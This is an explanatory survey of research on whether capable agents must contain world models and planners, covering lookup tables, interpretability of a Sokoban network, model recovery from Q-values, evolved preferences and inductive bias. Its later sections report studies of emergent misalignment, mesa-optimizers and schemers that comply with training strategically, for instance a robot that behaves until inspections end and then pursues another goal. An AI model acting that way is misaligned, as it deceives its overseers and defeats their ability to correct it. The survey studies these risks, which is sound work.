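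He calls his proposal neither a theorem nor a conjecture, because a conjecture has to be a mathematical statement that is either true or false, and his inequality isn't one yet. He has specified the types of input and output for struct and the performance score, but not how to calculate them. The score could be expected utility, but that requires a probability for each environment, and if there are infinitely many environments, they can't all be equally probable. The largest gap is the definition of struct, which requires specifying what makes something a model of something else and what distinguishes a planner from a rule of thumb.

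The limit on length implies that a successful program must be a compressed version of the table, but it does not determine the kind of compression. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have 10²⁰ entries. Column addition replaces it with a few lines, and nobody would call column addition an agent. The score in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* has the same limitation. For a table with m entries of b bits each, the score is log₂ m/(mb), which is about six millionths for the robot's table. A low score can reveal that a system is an inefficient table, but a high score would not reveal whether the system plans.

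Altair suggests that one could also exclude tables by adding environments for which they have no rows. This excludes any particular table, but a larger table can cover any larger finite collection of environments for a fixed number of steps, so some limit on table size is still necessary.

### Searches that somebody else has done

A program can be short, perform well and contain no planner if somebody did the planning beforehand. Flint imagines finding a serious security flaw in a widely used operating system and programming his computer to wait 24 hours, then use the flaw to take over many other computers. From the outside, his computer seems to steer distant machines, but it has neither a world model nor a planning routine.

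Eigil Rischel, another commenter, replied that almost no initial state of a computer includes such a program, so we have to count the programmer as part of the system. Flint answered that almost no arrangement of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen atoms includes a programmer either. If improbable starting points need an explanation, the programmer needs explaining more than the program does. Adam Jermyn's better reply was that the computer doesn't steer robustly. The program stops working once somebody repairs the flaw, whereas an agent could look for another.

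Jermyn's reply preserves the claim about the program itself, but only for systems that can cope with changes nobody planned for. Garrabrant's longer version preserves the claim for all systems by considering their history. That version is less useful to the robot's owner, who wants to know what is in the machine now, because it shows only that there was an agent somewhere in the machine's past.

Flint also describes a central computer that sends out simple robots every day. Each evening it finds the robots that collected the most of some resource, and the next day it sends out more like them. The system gets better at collecting the resource, but it is hard to say where its world model is. To speed this up, the owner could have the computer learn from the robots' video recordings to predict how well a new design would do, and search for designs with good predictions. The system would then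 have an obvious world model and planner. Flint concludes that engineers have settled on a clean way to organize information for choosing actions, but that natural processes may not all organize it that way.

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a March 2026 post, applies the idea of earlier optimization to language models. It suggests that a language model is a huge collection of short computations that the model selects and combines, and that training may have done most of the optimizing. In 2019, its author would have expected systems as capable as those of 2026 to pursue goals ruthlessly, but they seemed capable "without apparent agent structure".

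Commenters objected that simple parts show little about the whole, since one can build any program out of logic gates. The post treats the single word that a model adds at each step as a bottleneck of about ten bits, but a commenter pointed out that later steps can also use internal results from earlier ones. The post says that long chains of written reasoning complicate its account. It also infers a lack of agent structure largely from how the models behave. But a planner can act like a collection of habits when its tasks require nothing more, just as a table can act like a planner, so one would have to look inside the network to tell whether it has that structure.

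### Planning without a stored model

Another of Flint's examples is neither too large, like a lookup table, nor too rigid, like a prepared program. He takes an agent that forms a world model and then plans with it, and shows how to write a program that arrives at the same plan without storing the model. The program begins with any plan. It then draws some possible world models at random, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each model, with larger adjustments for models that fit better. It then discards the models and repeats these steps with new ones.

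For example, the robot has to decide how hard to turn a wrench. The evidence gives a probability of 0.8 that the best force is 10 units and 0.2 that it is 20, and the penalty for an error is the square of its size. An ordinary planner would store both probabilities and calculate the best compromise, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. Flint's program starts at an arbitrary force and draws the two possibilities equally often. When it draws the first, it moves a small fraction of the way towards 10. When it draws the second, it moves a quarter of that fraction of the way towards 20. With small enough steps, it settles close to 12. It never needs to store the two probabilities together to represent the robot's beliefs.

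A reader asked how a program could use models without having them. The program needs the evidence and a way to score models against it, so the information is there. But it works out its beliefs about the bolt and its choice of force together, and an engineer who searched its memory for an overall model of the world would find only the current plan and a few discarded candidates. Flint suspects that modelling and planning could be entangled even further. He concludes that the best agents can't all be neatly separated into a model and a planner, because every separated agent has an entangled counterpart that eventually reaches the same plan.

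This is a serious problem for Altair's approach as well as Wentworth's. Flint's program is about as short as the planner, so a limit on length doesn't rule it out, but it generally takes more computation. The lookup table answers quickly but takes up too much space. To rule out both, a theorem would have to limit computing time as well as length. Flint says it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of his program has to separate modeling from planning. No one in the discussion proves this.

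A limit on computing time would also affect planners. With five actions and ten readings at each step, a six-step job can go in 50⁶, or more than 15 billion, ways. A robot that checked each one separately would avoid storing a table but take a great deal of time. Flint notes that a general planning program, such as an approximation of AIXI, would do nothing of interest if connected to real sensors and motors, because it would be too slow. Having a model and a search is therefore not enough to steer the world, though Wentworth claims only that it is necessary.

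### What the information theorems leave open

Harwood, Faustino and Altair write that their approach, measuring the information in an optimal policy, "sidesteps questions of the structure and architecture" of the agent. They describe the need for a world model as one component of the agent structure problem. Their theorem doesn't address whether the agent has a planner or a representation of its values.

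The same limit applies to the methods that Richens et al. and Cifuentes use to recover transition probabilities, because these methods use only the agent's choices. If a planner, a table and one of Flint's programs always make the same choices, an investigator will recover the same probabilities from all three. More precise estimates or weaker assumptions wouldn't change this.

Results about memory refer to something inside the agent, but a table can satisfy them. Nayebi's memory theorem requires an agent to distinguish certain histories, and the table robot does so by tracking its position in the table. Nayebi expects "modular specialization" to emerge in capable systems of many designs, but the theorems don't require separate modules.

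The information theorems could still answer part of the question. They rule out agents that perform well on a demanding range of tasks without the necessary information, so a theorem about structure would only have to cover how the remaining agents organize and use that information. Altair's limit on length would exclude the largest tables, and a limit on computing time might exclude the slowest entangled programs. Someone would then have to prove that the remaining agents contain a planner, which would require a definition of a planner that doesn't depend on its behaviour.

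## What trained networks turn out to contain

Watching a robot can't show whether it plans its actions or looks them up, so some researchers examine the internal activity of trained networks. They read this activity while a network runs, then change it and see how the network's behaviour changes.

### A planner that nobody designed

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates these numbers three times before each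 move.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. A lookup table with the same behaviour wouldn't meet this definition.

They looked for the plan with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. One probe used the 32 numbers for a square to predict the direction in which the next box would leave that square, if any did. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the network had to wait five moves before starting, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

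A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the network's activations would change its route. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the short route's squares, and the pattern for the direction they wanted to the start of the long route. The network had to work out the rest of the long route itself. This table shows the percentage of levels that it then solved by the long route, and the percentage when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

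| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random patterns varied widely, but the difference was clear, especially in the third layer. The paths also became readable during training at about the time the network began to solve more levels when it had to wait.

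The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it starts with a blocked route and then replaces it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in a network of the same design. The three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store paths. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The network starts paths at both the boxes and the targets, and its weights extend them one square at a time until they meet. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace them.

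When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the success rate fell by 41.3 per cent.

The weights that extend a path encode where each push takes a box, which is part of a transition function. The network therefore has something like a world model and a search process, but the same weights serve both. This is closer to Flint's entangled programs than to the separate search process Wentworth describes.

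The network's values also differ from its training reward. Training penalized each move by 0.1, but the values along a path don't fall as the path gets longer. The network tends to take short routes because they usually connect a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

The network's design suits the game unusually well, since it stores a set of numbers for every square and updates them repeatedly. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in one playing a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. The theorem about agents with many goals doesn't predict the Sokoban result, because this network has only one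 kind of goal and a stuck box can never be freed.

### Recovering a model from an agent's values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, whose co-authors include Richens, tested more directly whether training on several goals gives an agent a world model. They studied agents that learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action, for a given state and goal, is the total reward the agent expects after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Accurate Q-values satisfy

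Q(s, a, g) = Σ P_ss′(a) × M(s′, g),

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′, and M(s′, g) is the reward for reaching s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Ordinary training adjusts the Q-values to fit the environment. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts the transition probabilities until the equation holds.

Suppose a lift button takes the factory robot to the workshop, the store or the office. For one goal, these places are worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. If the button's Q-value is 0.9, it never leads to the office, but it could lead to either of the others. For a second goal, the workshop is worth 0.8 and the store 0.4. If the button's Q-value is now 0.7, it leads to the workshop with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Each goal adds an equation for the transition probabilities. Letcher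 and colleagues prove that in a finite environment with random results, as many goals as there are states are almost always enough to determine these probabilities. If each action always has the same result in a given state, almost any single reward function is enough.

The first test of the method used a small world of four connected rooms. One goal was enough for near-perfect recovery when the outcome of each move was certain, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

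Letcher and colleagues then trained an agent to move the tip of a two-jointed simulated arm to any of four positions. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. P-learning depends on how the agent's values for successive states relate to each other, so errors shared by those states may have little effect on the recovered model. When they trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, the policies did almost as well as possible at reaching a more distant position, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular speed, although the original agent had never had a goal involving speed.

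In another experiment, one agent was trained to drive a car to certain positions on a hill and another to reach certain speeds. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The agents had apparently learned nearly the same model, including its mistakes, or else the recovery method added the same mistakes to both.

With the arm, larger networks tended to perform better and to give more accurate models. The rank correlation between an agent's performance and the error of its model was −0.98. This is good evidence that competence and information about the environment are linked in practice, even with far fewer goals than the proofs require. But the theorems don't guarantee a unique model from four goals in a continuous environment, so the smoothness of the network that represents the recovered model may have helped the recovery.

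The experiment also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. The agent had the information needed to reach a given speed, but Letcher and colleagues had to extract it and train another policy to use it. Their method requires access to the agent's Q-values and reward functions, and they haven't extended it to agents that see only part of their environment or tested it on very large agents.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

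In 2023 several teams showed that probes could read the state of an Othello board from the activity of networks trained only to predict moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether a network uses the underlying state when it learns a new task.

Vafa and colleagues' main example is planetary motion. Johannes Kepler found that planets follow ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

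They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. It predicted the rest poorly. They next trained it further on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that described its predicted forces. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

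They found a similar weakness in Othello. Networks that usually produced legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to determine what could come next. In a test with small, artificial tasks, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello games scored 0.62 out of 1 at distinguishing different boards, while an untrained one scored 0.84.

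In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure with planets to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval a separate code, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it had difficulty representing accurate distances and therefore Newton's law. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks learned to keep small errors from building up.

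The networks still didn't learn Newton's law until Liu and colleagues limited how much of the past they could see. If a planet is at position r(t) and was at r(t − Δt) one step earlier, its next position is approximately

2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a(t) is its acceleration. A network that sees only two positions therefore needs to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. In such a network, a linear probe could read the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, but the shape of the ellipse less well, at about 0.9. In a network that saw 100 positions, the results were reversed, at about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

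The network that saw more positions also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of noise. So a developer who kept whichever network predicted best would keep the one that represented Kepler's ellipses more accurately than Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues simplified the original problem, for example by using only one interval between observations. Their probes also show what information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it. Still, their result is a clear case where selecting for performance favours a less general account of the world.

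### Why these failures don't contradict the theorems

The orbit predictor has no goals and takes no actions that affect the planets. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observations, from action-conditioned models, which predict how an environment responds to an action. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to action-conditioned models. Even for these, it limits only the error in the probabilities of the next state and does not cover the laws behind them. For a single planet, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same next position, so a model can predict the orbit very well without representing the force.

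A network trained to steer a spacecraft might still not learn the force of gravity, because a navigator who fires the engine in short bursts could calculate a new ellipse after each burst without using the force. If another heavy body came close, however, the spacecraft's path would no longer be an ellipse and the navigator would need a better model. Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets because they were small, so the network never had to handle such a case in training.

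Predicting Othello moves is more like the goals that concern only the next step, because two boards with the same legal moves are equivalent for predicting the next move. Those boards may lead to different legal moves later, but the network receives all the moves played so far each time and can work out the relevant parts of the board again. It doesn't have to keep the whole board in memory, unlike the robot outside the engineer's office, which had to remember whether the engineer had left.

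The studies also use different tests for a world model. Richens and colleagues ask whether someone could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Vafa and colleagues ask whether the network relies on the true state when it learns something new from a few examples. A network could pass the first test and fail the second if it contained the information but its later training didn't use it.

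Explicit world models can fail in a similar way. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests models trained to predict an environment so that agents can plan with them. A model trained on the Push-T task predicts poorly in Avoid-T, even though Avoid-T only combines familiar states and actions in new ways. An agent that planned well with this model in Push-T could have high regret in Avoid-T, and its success in Push-T wouldn't reveal the problem.

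### How far ahead language models plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply a strict test of planning to language models. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Being able to read a later word from the model's activity isn't enough, because output can be predictable without being planned, as when a program prints the even numbers in order.

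Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented "accountant" before the model wrote the article. Switching such features off made successful models less likely to choose "an", and making them five times stronger helped models that had failed.

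Rhyming couplets require more planning, because the second line has to lead up to its last word. The largest model Hanna and Ameisen tested on couplets rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. When they strengthened the features for a different rhyme, the model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words had. The model had chosen a rhyme in advance without planning the line around it. They did find a few features that prepared short phrases, such as "in the night".

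These results don't set a limit on language models in general, because an earlier study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did plan a line around its rhyme, and much larger models now exist. In these results, planning is a collection of separate abilities, which a model learns first for common and simple tasks. This partly supports the view that language models are large collections of short computations, and gives little support to the view that they run one general search process.

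### How nearly present agents meet the assumptions

An agent built on a language model is goal-conditioned, since a user can give it almost any goal in words. It meets few of the other assumptions that Richens and colleagues make. It usually sees only part of its environment, such as a few files in a large software project. Its environment changes for reasons other than its actions, and some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone. It usually chooses its words partly at random. Cifuentes's theorem allows random choices and partial observability, but still requires a limit on regret for every goal.

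The best-known measurements of how well such agents handle long tasks come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports the length of task that a system can complete with a given probability, such as 50 or 80 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A regret of at most 0.5 on ten-hour goals would be enough for Richens and colleagues' theorem. A 50 per cent horizon of ten hours corresponds to a regret of 0.5 on those goals only if the best policy would always succeed.

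A more serious problem is that the horizon describes performance across a collection of tasks. The system might complete half of the ten-hour tasks every time and never complete the other half. If someone could complete those tasks, the system's regret on them is 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. An 80 per cent horizon has the same problem, because the system may fail every time at one task in five.

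Nayebi's theorems do use average regret, but over bets that test particular transitions or predictions. METR's tasks aren't designed to do this. A programming task that takes a person ten hours might consist of many easy steps, and the agent can run its program, see an error and correct it. It may therefore need to know very little at the start about which changes will work, whereas the robot with the stuck bolt has to raise the correct arm before its first attempt. So the time a task takes a person doesn't correspond to any particular depth of goal.

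An agent's overall score also doesn't show whether it failed because it misunderstood its environment, forgot something or didn't correct a mistake. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites results from TRIP-Bench, a test in which agents may use more than 150 tool calls in one task. Agents succeeded at most half the time on its easy tasks and less than 10 per cent of the time on its hardest. To separate these causes of failure, the paper proposes changing one thing at a time, for example by putting an error in a tool's output or adding a fact that contradicts a later one. It leaves the experiments to future work.

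A closer test of the theorems would give an agent pairs of alternatives like those in the proof. For example, a program might contain a test that passes only some of the time. The agent would have to bet on the number of passes in ten runs, as the robot did with the stuck bolt. It could not be allowed to run the test before betting, because it could then learn the answer during the task. An investigator could then measure regret on a defined family of goals and compare the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

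## From the best possible agent to the one that training or evolution finds

The theorems about world models and memory assume an agent that already performs well. They don't show that any process will produce such an agent, or which agent it will produce when several perform equally well. The answers depend on how evolution and training work.

### What natural selection maximizes

Biologists often describe organisms as if they had goals, saying for example that a cactus grows spines "in order to" keep animals from eating it. The philosopher Samir Okasha examined this habit in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review, Okasha thinks that treating the cactus as an agent is often justified, but that treating natural selection as an agent that picks the best design often causes confusion. Models in which selection maximizes fitness, or success in leaving descendants,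 rest on restrictive assumptions that don't always hold. Okasha concludes that no general theoretical argument shows that selection maximizes fitness, so biologists have to check case by case.

Heredity alone can keep the best type from taking over. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with none, who are more vulnerable to malaria, and people with two, who have a severe blood disease. But two parents with one copy each will, on average, pass on no copies to a quarter of their children and two copies to another quarter. If the relative fitness of people with one, no and two copies is 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the population settles at an equilibrium where the sickle-cell version makes up one in nine of all copies of this gene, and only about 20 per cent of newborns have exactly one sickle-cell copy.

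Okasha also argues that an organism counts as an agent only if its traits evolved for a single purpose, its own fitness. Some flowering plants fail this test because genes in their mitochondria stop them from producing pollen, which helps those genes spread but isn't a goal of the plant. Wilson replies that unity of purpose comes in degrees, and that we still regard people as agents when their aims conflict.

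### When evolution supplies preferences

Evolution can equip an animal with fixed responses or with preferences that guide its choices. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares what each requires. Suppose an animal meets 20 kinds of food, two at a time. A fixed response for every pair requires 190 rules, while preferences require only 20 values, one per food, and a way to compare them. With three foods there are three pairs and three values, so preferences save nothing.

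Preferences are also useful when an animal faces situations that its ancestors never met. Robson considers an animal that must learn which of two places is better for finding food. It has too few offspring to judge the places by how many it produces in each, but it can quickly learn where it eats more. A preference for food in effect gives it the experience of many earlier animals. The animal then pursues food, although selection favors animals that leave more offspring.

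Such an animal can do well without being optimal. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to learn which source was better, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. Reaching the maximum exactly often requires an extremely complicated strategy.

Evolved preferences may also differ from a fixed utility function. Suppose an animal can sense only whether an amount of food is above or below some threshold. If two amounts fall on the same side, it has to guess which is larger. Robson shows that it makes the fewest mistakes, 25 per cent, when the threshold is the median amount available. The threshold should therefore rise when food becomes more plentiful, so a meal that used to feel large now feels small. With nine well-placed thresholds, the animal would choose wrongly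 5 per cent of the time. As finer discrimination requires fewer resources, the animal's choices become more like those of an agent with a fixed utility function.

### When everyone shares the same risk

When a risk affects everyone at once, selection may not favour the rule that produces the most offspring on average. Robson (1996) showed this in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, explains the result with one of Robson's examples.

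Suppose that organisms breed once and then die, and that each inherits one of two rules. Under the shared-risk rule, the weather decides for everybody: in half of all years each organism leaves nine offspring, and in the other half each leaves one. Under the separate-risk rule, each organism has its own 50 per cent chance of leaving 8.5 offspring, and otherwise leaves one. (The 8.5 can be an average of eight and nine.)

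The shared-risk rule produces more offspring on average, 5 compared with 4.75. But in a large population, good and bad luck cancel out among organisms with separate risks, so their number multiplies by about 4.75 every year. The shared-risk group multiplies by nine in a good year and doesn't grow in a bad one. After five good years and five bad ones, it has multiplied by 9⁵, or about 59,000, while the other group has multiplied by 4.75¹⁰, or about 5.8 million. The shared-risk group finishes ahead only if at least eight of the ten years are good, which happens about 5 per cent of the time.

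As in Kelly betting, what matters in the long run is the average logarithm of growth:

g = Σ p(s) ln r(s),

where p(s) is the probability of a year of type s and r(s) is the average number of offspring per organism in such a year. Here g is 1.10 for the shared risk and 1.56 for the separate risks.

From an individual's point of view, the fittest rule looks irrational. It offers the same odds as the other rule but a prize of 8.5 offspring instead of nine. Any individual that cared only about having more offspring would choose the shared risk. So no utility function that rises with an individual's own number of offspring can represent the fittest rule.

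Okasha sets out when maximizing expected utility gives the fittest behaviour. If all risks are separate, utility can equal the number of offspring. If all risks are shared, it can equal the logarithm of that number. If there are risks of both kinds, utility has to depend on how many offspring an individual has relative to the population average, because nine offspring are worth less in a year when everybody has nine. But most organisms could hardly keep track of how many offspring the others have, so Okasha finds it plausible that evolution produces creatures that don't maximize expected utility. In Heller and Nehama's version of the result, agents have a logarithmic utility for shared risks and a linear one for separate risks, so they would need to know which risks they share.

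Shared risk can also favour random choice. In an example that Robson takes from Theodore Bergstrom, squirrels that gather enough nuts for a long winter have a 50 per cent chance of surviving the autumn, while those that gather only enough for a short winter have a 75 per cent chance. If 5 per cent of winters are long, a squirrel is more likely to survive by gathering less. But if every squirrel did so, the first long winter would kill them all. The fastest-growing type chooses at random, gathering enough for a long winter 15 per cent of the time. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not cover this type, because it assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

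### How training chooses among equal scores

When many settings of a network's weights get the same score, the one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts, which examples come first and which settings are easiest to reach.

A very small network can show all three effects. Suppose the factory robot judges whether its job is finished by calculating

w₁ × machine + w₂ × lamp.

"Machine" is 1 if the machine works and 0 if it doesn't, and "lamp" is 1 if the lamp on the control panel is green and 0 if it isn't. The correct answer is the value of "machine". In training, the lamp is always accurate, so any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect score.

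Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. The inputs are always equal here, so both weights change by the same amount. If both start at 0, they end at 0.5. If w₁ starts at 0 and w₂ at 0.8, they end at 0.1 and 0.9, and the robot relies almost entirely on the lamp.

Now suppose both weights start at 0 again, but the robot can see only the lamp at first, so "machine" is always 0. Training raises w₂ to 1. When the robot can later see the machine as well, its answers are already right, so w₁ stays at 0. If it had seen only the machine at first, it would have ended up ignoring the lamp.

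Finally, suppose that the robot sees both from the start, but that the lamp is so bright that its signal is 3 instead of 1. The weights then go from 0 to 0.1 and 0.3, so the lamp contributes 0.9 of the answer and the robot relies mostly on it. Of all the pairs of weights with a perfect score, this pair has the smallest sum of squares. The training algorithm has no explicit rule favouring small weights, but its steps lead to them when it starts from zero. Researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias. It often favours solutions that are simple in some sense, which here means having small weights.

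*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar effect in language models. The researchers trained models on examples of bad medical advice. A model could fit these examples by giving bad advice only about medicine, or by becoming harmful in general. Ordinary training produced general harmfulness, even though all the examples were about medicine. To get a model that was harmful only about medicine, the researchers had to penalize changes in its behaviour on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted towards general harmfulness. The general solution also fitted the examples better for a given size of change to the weights.

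The starting point probably matters here too, because these models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* treats this as an important difference between AI training and natural selection. Systems learn early what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness", which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations, although a system can understand honesty without caring about it. But human writing also describes malice, and the medical experiment suggests that later training can build on that too.

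### When a trained system searches for itself

Training may produce a system that runs its own search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches possible actions or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one the developers trained it on.

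They expect such systems mainly where tasks are varied. In a simplified model, training can make a total of N units of improvement to a system that will face B kinds of situation. It can spend P of these units on a general search procedure, which improves performance in every situation by f(P), and divide the rest among rules for particular situations. The improvement in each situation is then

(N − P)/B + f(P).

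Suppose that N is 100 and f(P) is √P. With four kinds of situation, the best choice is to use 4 units for search. With ten kinds, it is 25 units, and with 20 it is all 100, because rules for any one situation contribute so little by then.

The network must also be large enough to contain a search procedure, and training must be able to reach one through gradual changes. An inductive bias towards short descriptions makes search more likely, because a search procedure can replace a long list of rules, as the planner replaced the lookup table. A limit on computing time makes it less likely, because searching takes longer than following a rule.

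Hubinger and colleagues then explain why the system's objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Training can't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same behaviour. In one of their examples, a system learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where all the doors are red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things. Some objectives are also easier to learn or to use. For example, a system can check a lamp at a glance, but checking a repair may take an hour. Similarly, Robson's animals evolved to pursue food because it is a more useful guide than offspring.

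A system might also do what its trainers want strategically, to keep its objective from being changed so that it can pursue it later. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this requires the system to have an objective that extends beyond the current task, to understand that training may change that objective, and to expect that training will eventually stop.

### One record, several motives

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model*, start from the principle that training strengthens motivations that lead to rewarded behaviour. They sort these motivations into three kinds. A system may want reward, or want to be selected, for its own sake. It may be a schemer, which seeks selection as a means to some later goal. Or it may have a collection of drives and habits that together produce well-rewarded behaviour, though none aims at reward. All three can earn high scores, so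 which one develops depends partly on inductive biases.

Suppose the factory robot repaired every faulty machine in training. An inspector tested each machine and scored the repair, and the lamp was always accurate. At least five motives are consistent with this record.

| What moves the robot | Lamp stuck on green, inspections continue | Lamp accurate, inspections end |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a working machine | repairs | repairs |
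| Wants a green lamp | leaves the machine broken | repairs |
| Wants a high score | repairs | has no reason to repair |
| Wants to stay in service until inspections end, then pursue another goal | repairs | pursues the other goal |
| Has a habit of repairing any fault it sees | repairs | repairs |

Keeping the lamp green would expose only the robot that wants a green lamp. If the owner then trained that robot to repair machines whatever the lamp showed, it might come to want working machines, but it might also come to want high scores. *From personas to intentions* warns that training might improve a system's results in safety tests without changing its underlying motivations.

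The robot that wants working machines and the one with the habit behave alike throughout the table, but they would act differently if the usual repair stopped working, because only the first would have a reason to look for another method.

A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that different motivations can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but radically different outcomes later. It also acknowledges that the model omits something important, namely how a system's motivations might change when the system reflects on them. A robot might notice that it has only ever cared about the lamp and decide that it ought to care about the machine, or the reverse, and we could not tell which from its training scores.

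### What behaviour reveals about new settings

Even when an investigator knows an agent's goals, the agent's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much past behaviour can reveal. It assumes that the agent chooses whatever its world model predicts will work best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was trained.

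In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the records, 40 per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A works for half of these and treatment B for all of them. Among the other 60 per cent, each treatment works for a third. The AI therefore prefers B. Its owners want to use it for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

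It might seem obvious that B will work for everyone. But some unrecorded trait, such as a patient's general fitness, may affect both blood pressure and the response to treatment. Nobody has seen how the 60 per cent respond when their blood pressure is healthy. The records are compatible with at least two world models:

| Share of all patients helped when everyone takes the drug | Treatment A | Treatment B |
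|---|---:|---:|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the first model, A helps none of the 60 per cent and B helps two thirds of them. In the second, A helps all of them and B helps none. An AI with either model would have made the same choices in training, but an AI with the first would now choose B, and an AI with the second would choose A.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the record rules out a decision. In this example, B is known to help 40 per cent of all patients and A is known to help 20 per cent, which gives B an advantage of 0.2. Results from the untested 60 per cent could reverse that. If 80 per cent of patients had healthy blood pressure in the records, and the treatments worked equally well for them, B's advantage would be 0.4. The untested 20 per cent would be too few to reverse it, so the investigator could be sure that the AI would not choose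 A.

Records from more environments narrow the possibilities. In the extreme case of Richens and Everitt's causal theorem, an investigator can recover the agent's whole causal model. At the other extreme, Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, no record can rule out any decision.

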